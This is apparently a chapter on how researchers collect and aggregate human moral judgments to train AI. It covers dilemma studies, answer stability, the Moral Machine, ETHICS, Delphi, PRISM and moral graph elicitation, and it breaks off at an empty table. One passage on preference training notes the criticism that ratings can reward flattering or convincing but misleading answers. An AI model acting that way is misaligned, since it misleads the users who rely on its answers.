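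For *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) wrote 38 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, the head of France's biomedicine agency must decide whether to try a new definition of death that would allow many more organ transplants but deny a few patients the chance of resuscitation. In the first study, 545 German-speaking participants found these cases more typical of real life and less absurd than 15 trolley-type dilemmas. Average verdicts on the two sets didn't differ significantly, but across all 53 cases, participants were more willing to endorse the proposed action when the case seemed more plausible (a correlation of 0.49).

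That correlation alone doesn't show that plausibility changes verdicts, because the cases differ in many other ways. But Körner and Deutsch also cite an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to break a moral norm in implausible versions of dilemmas than in plausible ones. Someone who says no to the footbridge case may do so partly because she doubts that one man's body would stop a trolley. A model trained on her answer may learn that she objects to sacrificing people, even if she said no because of that doubt.

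The format of a question can even reverse which of two acts people judge worse. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated each act separately, but the indirect killing worse when they saw the two together. This happened even when the same people did both tasks. Landy and colleagues take this as evidence that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot to suit the task. An AI developer who collects separate ratings and one who collects pairwise comparisons could therefore end up with opposite rankings, and repeating either survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

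Most studies of wording give different versions to different people, which can hide how many people would change their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for giving both versions to the same people. Suppose 60 percent say yes to one version and 50 percent say yes to the other. If the same people had answered both, anywhere from 10 to 90 percent might have switched. Some people would switch even if the wording stayed the same, so the study also needs a group that sees the same version twice. If 24 percent switch when the wording changes and 14 percent switch when it doesn't, the new wording accounts for about 10 points.

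### Telling a change of mind from noise

Response stability doesn't distinguish people who change their minds from people who are undecided. Suppose two volunteers each see the same pair ten times. The first picks A five times and then B five times. The second answers A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, A, B. Both have a stability of 50 percent, but the first switched once and the second switched seven times. A builder therefore needs to record the order of the answers.

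*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* used this idea to test whether people had reasons for changing their trolley verdicts. If they did, the new verdicts should mostly have lasted. But among the 241 participants who returned for a third round, those who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change their verdict on that case in the third. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one case after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19 percent of the earlier reversals. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so some of the other reversals could also have had good reasons behind them, but these figures suggest that most reversals were noise.

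Repeating a pair within one session gives another estimate of noise. Keswani and colleagues' sessions averaged about 22 minutes, and few people revise their moral outlook in that time. A volunteer's views may be changing if she contradicts herself more often as the gap between answers grows, but there is no sign of change if she does so as often within a session as between sessions. In the same study, models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more errors on later answers.

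They then looked for different ways in which people change by splitting participants into four groups, using the medians of response stability and model stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied more on their most important feature, after starting with a wider mix |
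| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little; kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but the weights shifted |

The first two groups simplified their decisions as they went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired, or may have been working out what they cared about most. The third group may have weighed many considerations in much the same way each time and found the two options in each repeated pair nearly equal. The fourth group answered faster than the third, possibly because they were careless, though some may have been judging each case afresh.

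The evidence that the fourth group changed their priorities is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured shifts in weights as a running total, which can only go up, so random errors in fitting the models would also make it rise from session to session. The fourth group's total was unusually large, but erratic answers will produce erratic weights even if people's priorities stay the same.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't show why a person changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

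### Which answer a system should follow

When the volunteer's answers change, a system could follow her first answers, her latest ones or some combination. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why she changed. If she got tired and began looking only at drinking, her early answers are better because she was still considering everything on the screen. If she learned during the study that drinking mattered less to her than she had thought, her later answers are better. If she was wavering, neither set is more reliable, and her usual answer is the best summary.

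Some methods give a participant's recent choices more weight. This helps if she changed her mind, but it favours the wrong answers if she had grown tired, and it mostly discards useful data if she was wavering. Other methods treat inconsistent answers as noise, so they could mistake a real change of mind for an error. Developers need some evidence about which kind of change is most common in the data before they choose a method.

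Asking people to reflect before they answer can push their answers in a particular direction as well as making them more careful. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people who thought about their reasons first became more sensitive to moral norms. Those answers suit a builder who wants to know what people endorse on reflection, but not one who wants to predict public reaction.

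When an adviser serves one person and her answers conflict, the simplest solution is to show her both and ask which she stands by. She may say she changed her mind, made a mistake, or still can't decide, and indecision is worth recording too.

A system that decides about other people needs a different approach to close calls. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients care who is chosen even if the volunteer is indifferent between them. Suppose she picks A 55 percent of the time. A system that always follows her most likely answer will give A the kidney every time, even though her preference is slight. If the hospital knows how often she wavers, it can settle such cases by a lottery or some other rule it is prepared to defend to both patients.

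## What a system learns when it is trained on moral judgments

A hospital can show its kidney volunteer two of her answers that conflict and ask which she stands by. Developers who train a model on the answers of thousands of strangers rarely do this, so the model learns from their first answers. The developers gather cases, collect verdicts on them, combine the verdicts into labels, fit a model to the labels and apply it to new cases. Each step loses information that later steps can't recover.

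Three projects collected moral judgments on a large scale. On the Moral Machine, a website from 2016, visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. ETHICS, from 2020, is a set of moral questions for testing language models. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, gave a moral judgment on any situation a visitor typed in. Developers now shape chat assistants in other ways, but the three projects' researchers described their data and methods in detail. Outsiders can therefore trace each step, which is seldom possible with a commercial model.

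### Gathering the cases

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) examined public opinion on how self-driving cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. A program generated cases in which a car's brakes fail and the car can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. The groups could differ in species (humans or pets), number, sex, age, fitness and social status. The program also varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. It drew nearly all its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities.

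The dilemmas differed in no other way, except that some included extra characters, such as criminals and doctors. The characters were never the respondent's relatives, nobody had promised them anything, and every death was certain. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty and relationships, and that real cars would never know so much about the people in front of them.

The cases in the ETHICS dataset are more ordinary. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset to test whether language models could predict moral judgments that most people share. Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duties, character traits, how pleasant an experience is, and commonsense morality. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards a lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. Online workers wrote most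 of the examples, and the researchers took some longer ones from Reddit. They excluded moral dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing, so a model could get every answer right without learning anything about hard cases.

Most of Delphi's data came from other researchers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of work first released in 2021, describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments converted from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday situations, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and 21,000 from ETHICS.

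Social Chemistry and Moral Stories supplied about 97 percent of the Norm Bank. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that both draw entirely or substantially on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", so the Norm Bank probably has some of the same gaps, such as problems that the forum's users never think to ask about.

The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made. For example, a program took the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", changed "kind" to "rude", and recorded disagreement with the new sentence as another judgment. It also varied punctuation and grammar. These extra items help a model handle different phrasing, but they contain no new information about what anyone thinks.

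Many Norm Bank cases are only a few words long, such as "stealing money if you are bored". A reader can't tell who is stealing, from whom or how much. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, and they doubt that anyone can say in advance which details a moral judgment needs.

### Collecting the verdicts

The Moral Machine website collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors, who chose to come to the site, resemble internet users who like technology and are interested in driverless cars. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

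The format also limited what visitors could express. Someone who thought a car should ignore whether a pedestrian is rich still had to choose between the rich pedestrian and the poor one, much as Thurstone's students in 1927 had to pick the worse of two crimes. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-style choice had made people seem to want lives treated unequally.

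Random clicks from indifferent visitors would have cancelled out, so some visitors must have leaned towards saving the rich. But a person can lean towards saving a doctor and still think that nobody should program a car to do so. A click doesn't separate that leaning from a view about how cars should be programmed, and only the view about programming answers the question a car manufacturer has to settle.

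ETHICS and the Norm Bank have narrower groups of contributors. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When they gave the commonsense test to annotators in India, the answers matched the labels 93.9 percent of the time, but the researchers had already removed most of the questions on which people were likely to disagree.

Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's contributors as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They relied on the original datasets' papers for this because they had no access to the workers. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the Delphi team's description of the judgments as diverse. They pointed out that even a demographically mixed group may not hold varied moral views, and that nobody seemed to have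 asked the workers about theirs.

### Turning disagreement into one label

Most training methods need a single correct answer for each case, so developers have to decide how to handle disagreement. In the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues averaged over it by calculating, for each feature, how much more often people spared characters with one version of it than with the other. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old. If one group is young, the other is old and exactly one survives, that means about three in four choices spared the young.

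A worldwide average like this hides large differences between countries. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by their results, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. A car programmed with the global figure would not match either group's preference.

For the ETHICS dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues had other workers relabel each scenario and threw out any with low agreement. They kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent of voters agreed. This is reasonable for a test of widely shared judgments, but it leaves a model trained on the dataset with no examples of cases that divide people.

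The researchers checked whether their models could recognize such cases anyway. They collected about 1,000 disputed posts and measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the three models they report scored 56, 58 and 69 percent.

Majority voting is another common method. Suppose 60 percent of people think an act is wrong, and a developer asks three of them at random. The chance that at least two say "wrong" is

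0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If 60 percent of people would say "wrong", the chance that a majority of 101 randomly chosen people says "wrong" is about 98 percent. Collecting more answers therefore makes the label a more reliable record of the majority view, but it leaves almost no sign in the labels that 40 percent of people disagree.

Majority labels can also contradict each other even when each worker's own views are consistent. Suppose a man told his sister he would help her move and then went to a football match. Three workers consider the following statements.

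| | He made a promise | Breaking a promise is always wrong | He did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's answers are consistent. Ben thinks some promises can be broken, and Carla thinks the man only said he would try. But a model trained on the bottom row would learn that the man broke a promise, that breaking promises is always wrong, and that he did nothing wrong. Developers are unlikely to notice the contradiction in a real dataset, where different workers usually label different items.

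Some researchers avoid voting by training a model to predict the whole spread of answers. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, accept that this describes people better, but ask what a machine should do once it has learned that 70 percent of people think an act is right and 30 percent think it is wrong. The answer depends on the act as well as the percentages. The machine can safely follow the majority if the act is lending a book, but if the act is reading someone's diary, the minority's objections might be a good reason not to do it.

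### Fitting the model

Researchers have used the Moral Machine to build several kinds of model. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) describes converting crash scenarios into comparative costs as a first step towards a system that can make such decisions ethically. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) counted how often each of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas followed or broke principles from several ethical theories. The analysis excluded sex, fitness and social status because these features make no difference under the theories. Some respondents probably based choices on those features, so the resulting profiles omit some of their reasons.

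Thirteen answers are also very few for working out which principle a person is following. If someone spares four children instead of one old man, she may want to save more lives or may favour the young. Researchers can separate these explanations across millions of randomly generated cases, but often not for one person.

Hendrycks and colleagues took several language models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on ETHICS. One of them, RoBERTa-large, got 90.4 percent of the ordinary commonsense test right. It got 63.4 percent on a harder version, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Much of its success on the ordinary test therefore seems to have come from those clues.

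These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what is possible now, but their mistakes are still useful to study. RoBERTa-large was trained on the part of ETHICS about pleasant experiences, using pairs of scenarios that workers had ranked. It then scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. But it scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at only 11.5. The model had learned which sorts of sentence people tend to rank higher, but not that more money is better than less.

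Delphi started from a language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That model had already received extra training on commonsense questions. After Delphi was trained on the Norm Bank, crowdworkers rated its judgments correct on 92.8 percent of 1,000 examples it hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent and its older GPT-3 60.2 percent.

Jiang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But part of Delphi's advantage came from training on the Norm Bank's style of question and answer. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when the researchers included a handful of examples in its instructions, and it's unlikely that these improved its grasp of morality that much.

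Adding data also brought diminishing returns. Delphi reached 86.9 percent on the researchers' automatic measure with only 0.1 percent of the training examples, and 93.2 percent with all of them. Variety mattered more than quantity. Delphi scored 89.7 percent after training on a mixture of simple cases, such as "speaking", and more detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", but only 87.1 percent after training on seven times as many examples that were all simple.

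### A feature missing from every case

A model can fit its data perfectly and still get an important kind of case wrong. Suppose the kidney volunteer judges a long series of rescues, and two rules could explain her answers. The counting rule picks the option that spares more people. The promise rule compares the same numbers, but first subtracts 3 from any option that breaks a promise.

If none of the cases involves a promise, the two rules always agree. Suppose a woman with a small boat has promised to fetch two people from a flooded house but could go to another house instead. Keeping her promise scores 2 under both rules.

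| People spared by breaking the promise | Counting rule | Promise rule's score for breaking it | Promise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tie | 2 − 3 = −1 | Keep |
| 3 | Break | 3 − 3 = 0 | Keep |
| 4 | Break | 4 − 3 = 1 | Keep |
| 5 | Break | 5 − 3 = 2 | Tie |
| 6 | Break | 6 − 3 = 3 | Break |

The rules give opposite answers as soon as breaking the promise would spare one more person. Collecting more cases without promises can't show which rule the volunteer follows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the reason clear:

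P(counting | answers) / P(promise | answers) = [P(counting) / P(promise)] × [P(answers | counting) / P(answers | promise)]

The last fraction compares how probable her answers are under each rule. The rules make the same prediction in every case without a promise, so the fraction equals 1 however many of those cases she has answered. It still equals 1 if she sometimes makes mistakes, as long as her mistakes are equally likely under both rules. A developer should therefore think the counting rule exactly as likely after seeing her answers as before.

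A few cases in which two possible rules give different answers would help show which rule a person follows. Suppose she gives the answer that matches her rule 86 percent of the time, and judges three different cases in which breaking a promise would spare one extra person. Each time she says to keep the promise, the odds that she follows a rule of keeping promises, rather than one of sparing the most people, rise by a factor of 0.86/0.14, or about 6. If she says so in all three cases, and her mistakes are independent, the odds rise by a factor of about 230.

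The data need cases in which keeping a promise conflicts with sparing more people. If keeping the promise always spares more people, both rules will agree, even though the cases mention promises. People are likely to disagree about such conflicts, so a developer who discards every case with low agreement may discard the evidence that would separate the rules.

Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the problem if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, because both rules will get the same score. Many statistical methods will produce the counting rule, because they give a feature no weight unless it helps fit the data. A language model may do better because its training data included other text about promises, but its answer will then come from the people who wrote that text rather than from the volunteer.

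Similarly, the Moral Machine's 39.61 million decisions can show very precisely how visitors weighed people's ages against the number of lives saved, but they contain no evidence about what those visitors would think if the driver had promised a passenger's mother to bring her daughter home safely.

### Applying the model to new cases

The public gave Delphi far more varied cases once it went online. It had received more than four million queries by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues revised their first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Users soon found absurd and offensive answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answer was "it's okay" for spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and changed to "wasteful" only at $15 billion. The website's operators added a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept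 terms and conditions before using it.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 percent of the sentences, and with about 6 percent of those about people's social or economic status. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how poor people are actually treated, which a model shouldn't confuse with what they are owed. Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

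In other cases Delphi treated matters of taste as wrongs. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 stories about odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. People had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong. The Delphi team had deliberately included social conventions in the Norm Bank, citing psychologists who argue that no clear line separates them from moral norms. Even if those psychologists are right, the people who rated the stories still saw the behaviour as trivial. Delphi's negative class covered everything from rudeness to killing, so it couldn't distinguish trivial wrongs from serious ones, although the accompanying text sometimes did.

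Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Delphi had learned general moral principles it had not been taught directly. They adapted three questionnaires psychologists use with people, rewording each question several times because Delphi's answers depended on phrasing. Delphi gave more weight to personal rights and freedoms than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that endorsed harming someone for a greater good.

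Delphi didn't apply these principles consistently. It approved of pulling the switch in the trolley problem but rejected pushing the man off the footbridge and all eight other sacrifices the researchers tried. It also condemned a family that ate its own dog after a car had killed it. Based on the questionnaires, the researchers had expected the opposite, because people who care mostly about rights and harm usually don't find that wrong.

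Researchers who studied Delphi conclude that its outlook resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels. The resemblance is plausible but doesn't prove that the labels caused it. None of the datasets recorded the workers' politics, so the researchers relied on surveys of similar workers. The underlying language model had also already learned from much other text, which may also have shaped Delphi's outlook.

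An audit of Delphi's political answers points in the same direction. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, took questions on social issues from ISideWith, a website that recommends parties to American voters, and turned them into statements for Delphi to judge. He treated the probability Delphi gave to "yes" as a forecast of how many people would say yes:

alignment = 1 − |share of the group saying yes − Delphi's probability of yes|

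If 80 percent of one party's supporters agree with a statement and Delphi's probability is 0.9, its alignment with that party is 0.9. If 50 percent of another party's supporters agree, its alignment with them is 0.6. Delphi's alignment with Democrats was 0.11 higher than its alignment with all the site's users, and its alignment with Republicans was 0.14 lower.

The site's users don't represent the American public, and Rystrøm warns that this makes it hard to tell whether the bias is in Delphi or in the comparison. An unusual mix of parties on the site would distort the average for all users but wouldn't by itself explain why Delphi was closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

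He also found no relationship between how uncertain Delphi was and how divided people were. Delphi gave confident answers to most questions, including very controversial ones. One would expect this from training on single labels, which give the model the winning answer but little information about how close the vote was.

### Description and prescription

Delphi's makers present it as a description of people's judgments, but Talat and colleagues argue that the output "it's wrong" is a prescription for what people ought to do. A warning on the website can't change that, they argue, because judging an act wrong already ranks it below the alternatives.

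Jiang and colleagues reply that they released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments without endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. That fairly describes their intentions, but Delphi gave answers like "it's rude," which don't describe people's judgments the way "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude" does. Adding whose judgment it was and how many people shared it would have met much of the objection.

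Developers use Delphi's predicted moral judgments to control other systems. The Delphi team used them to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and other researchers used them to steer software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In these uses the predictions work as rules, whatever Delphi's makers call them.

Talat and colleagues' other main objection is to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close to the truth, because there is a true weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. Shared prejudices don't cancel out, and Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility towards Roma people, the majority view in parts of Europe. They add that societies have improved their moral views through dissent and argument, and that nobody can argue with a model's average.

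Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, accept that crowds can be prejudiced. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later argued that principles and judgments should correct each other, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi only learns patterns from judgments, and they tried two ways of adding principles to correct those judgments.

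In one experiment, the Delphi researchers took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and asked workers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on these corrections, which in effect filled a gap in coverage, cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

Their other attempt combined Delphi's predictions with ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill". The system splits a situation into parts, gets a verdict on each part from Delphi and from the rules, and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 percent better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2 percent worse on the Norm Bank. The researchers had originally preferred learning from examples partly because it reduced their own influence on the system's values. Writing rules brings that influence back, though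 other people can read the rules and object to them.

Talat and colleagues would reject such a system even if it were accurate, because nobody is accountable for its verdicts. The workers who supplied the labels have no control over how the model recombines them. Talat and colleagues propose building specific safety features instead, and give the example of seat belts, which save lives without any model of ethics.

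Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, answer that AI systems already take part in decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that laws and human supervisors can't keep up with them. They consider an imperfect moral model better than systems that ignore human values. There is some evidence that such a model can help with narrow tasks. After training on 100 examples from a collection of hateful posts, Delphi detected such posts better than similar models that hadn't learned from the Norm Bank. In a task like that, people have decided what the system should look for and can take responsibility for the decision, but neither is true when the model answers any moral question it receives.

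### How today's language models differ

Chat assistants learn their moral dispositions less directly. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which includes much about promises, loyalty and blame. Developers then train it on examples of good responses and on ratings. As Rystrøm describes the usual method, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Many developers also write principles that a model can use to criticize and compare its own responses.

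The second model often uses the same kind of formula that turned the kidney volunteer's clicks into weights, but it scores responses instead of patients. This has an advantage, because a response, unlike a bare "it's wrong", can give reasons, mention exceptions or ask for missing details. But a rating reflects more than moral quality. Someone may prefer a response because it is clear, polite or flattering, and Rystrøm notes the criticism that this kind of training can reward convincing but misleading answers.

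The missing-feature problem also applies to training. If no rated conversation involves a promise that conflicts with someone's welfare, the ratings contain no evidence about how to weigh the two. Developers can partly fix this by giving the model a written principle to respect promises. But that principle doesn't specify whether keeping a promise matters as much as the welfare of three people or thirty, so the model has to get that from somewhere else.

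Language models increasingly act as well as talk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a program repeatedly has a model reason, act and observe the result, without a person guiding each step. A rater who approves of a single reply about sharing a colleague's files hasn't judged what such a system should do when it comes across those files halfway through another task. The textbook also describes how these systems increasingly adapt while in use, so what they do may depend on instructions and feedback that the original raters never saw.

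Developers still have to decide whose ratings to collect. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, draws on a much wider pool, with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. It includes samples designed to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants supplied the cases they rated by choosing what to talk about, though in some conversations they were encouraged to raise their values or controversial subjects.

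PRISM also links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Researchers can see who disagreed with whom, which they couldn't recover from a majority label. Kirk and colleagues found that the choice of raters affects which models rank highest. Most countries still have few participants. An even spread would have put only 20 in each country, and the British and American samples leave fewer for the rest.

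Research on training models to reflect many outlooks has grown quickly, and Jiang and colleagues now recommend this approach as the way to go beyond Delphi's narrow group of contributors. Kirk and colleagues propose letting users adjust a model to their own values within limits set by law and by its provider. Rystrøm suggests that Delphi could have offered a choice of ethical settings, but warns that personalised models might deepen political divisions. Personal settings also work best when a decision affects only the person who chose them. If two siblings with different settings ask their assistants who should look after their mother, the developer still has to decide how each assistant should treat the other sibling's interests.

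## Asking people for their reasons and values

A verdict or a rating doesn't record why someone gave it. If an AI developer asks people what they think matters and why, the developer can work out which of their reasons apply to a new case, instead of looking for the old case that resembles it most.

One pair of patients in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews shows the difference that asking for reasons makes. Patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One of them thought the other pros and cons cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. Another imagined that the dependent was a child, who would be a young adult by the time A died if A got the ten extra years. These two participants gave the same verdict, but if both patients had waited equally long, only the second participant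 would still have their reason for choosing A.

### How twenty people chose between patients

Keswani and colleagues asked members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of a patient should count, then judged three pairs of patients aloud. The researchers built one pair for each participant by setting two features the participant had just called relevant against each other. They took the other two pairs from the two-week study of repeated kidney choices, where many people had changed their answers on those pairs.

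People who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why. Some cared about waiting time because it indicated urgent need, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Suppose a patient joined the list seven years ago but started dialysis only last month. On grounds of fairness, she has as strong a claim as anyone else who has waited seven years, but she has little claim based on suffering on dialysis.

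Participants split in a similar way over drinking. Some asked whether the patient would take care of the new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. Ten years of sobriety might ease the first group's worry, but it wouldn't change the past behaviour that concerns the second. The kidney volunteer who marks down drinkers could hold either view, and we can't tell which from her clicks.

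Most participants began by simplifying the choice. They dropped features they thought irrelevant, such as how many hours the patient could work, and many also ignored small differences. One participant ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year gap in life expectancy. If the remaining features all favoured the same patient, people decided quickly. If not, some chose the patient favoured by the feature they ranked highest, and others gave each patient points.

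Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. Some wanted information that wasn't on the screen and said it might change their answer.

### What the choice formula leaves out

The formula that turns choices into weights can't capture some of the rules that participants described. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". The formula multiplies the weight on dependents by the difference in their number, so it treats the difference between one and two dependents the same as the difference between none and one. For this participant, the difference between one and two should add nothing.

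A developer who knows this can record whether a patient has dependents instead of how many. Other rules are harder to accommodate. Two participants counted dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar, so the weight changed from one pair to the next.

A developer would struggle to find such rules from one person's sixty answers alone, because six features can interact in 15 different pairs and each feature can also have a threshold. The developer can interview the person to learn which few possibilities to try.

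The interviews couldn't replace the choices, though. Many participants said that giving features weights came closest to what they had been doing, but when the researchers asked for the weights, people could only say which features mattered more. It makes sense to base the form of the model on people's reasons and estimate its numerical values from their choices. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest adding short interviews to surveys and building models that apply a person's rules first, then use weights when the rules don't settle the case. They haven't shown that such models predict better, and three pairs per person are too few to test this.

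### Turning an interview into a values card

Interviews by researchers are expensive, so Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot conduct them (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). Their method, moral graph elicitation, produces what they call an alignment target, a structured record that a developer could train a model to follow.

They define values more narrowly than most people do. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count a criterion for choosing as a value only if it is not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

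They describe a value as a list of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. A word like "honesty" then covers several values. One person who values honesty may pay attention to how strong the evidence is for what she is saying, while another may pay attention to whether her words feel true to who she is.

Each participant first picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer could ask what good thing the rule protects. If someone got stuck, it could ask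 for a story from their own life or about a person they admire.

GPT-4 then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up and chances to guide the user towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes. When a new card seemed to match an earlier one, the program showed the participant the earlier card instead, so that people with the same value would share a card.

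### Deciding which value is wiser

Participants then compared other people's cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

Since this is hard to judge in the abstract, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. In one, the narrator believed in discipline and often felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator realised that curiosity is a better route to growth. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, which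 for the astronomy story was "when motivation is an issue".

The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. To rank the cards, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google's founders invented for ranking web pages. PageRank models a reader who moves from card to card. She follows an arrow 85 percent of the time (the usual setting) and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrows, she always jumps to a random card. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it.

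On the homework question, participants agreed that igniting curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline. They found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other. The table gives the scores for a graph of just these three values, first with the one arrow participants agreed on, then with a hypothetical extra arrow from curiosity to family.

| Value | Discipline → curiosity | Discipline → curiosity → family |
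|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With the extra arrow, curiosity and family have each won one comparison, so a simple count of wins would leave them tied. PageRank puts family first because it beat a value that had itself beaten another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. PageRank doesn't directly penalise losses, so with only the original arrow, discipline and family have the same score, although discipline lost a comparison and family didn't.

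A model using the graph would work out the context at each point in a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for that context and follow the card's list. If a parent asking about homework began to panic, the context would change and another card would apply.

### What 500 Americans produced

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers judged it by six criteria.

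| Criterion | What it requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
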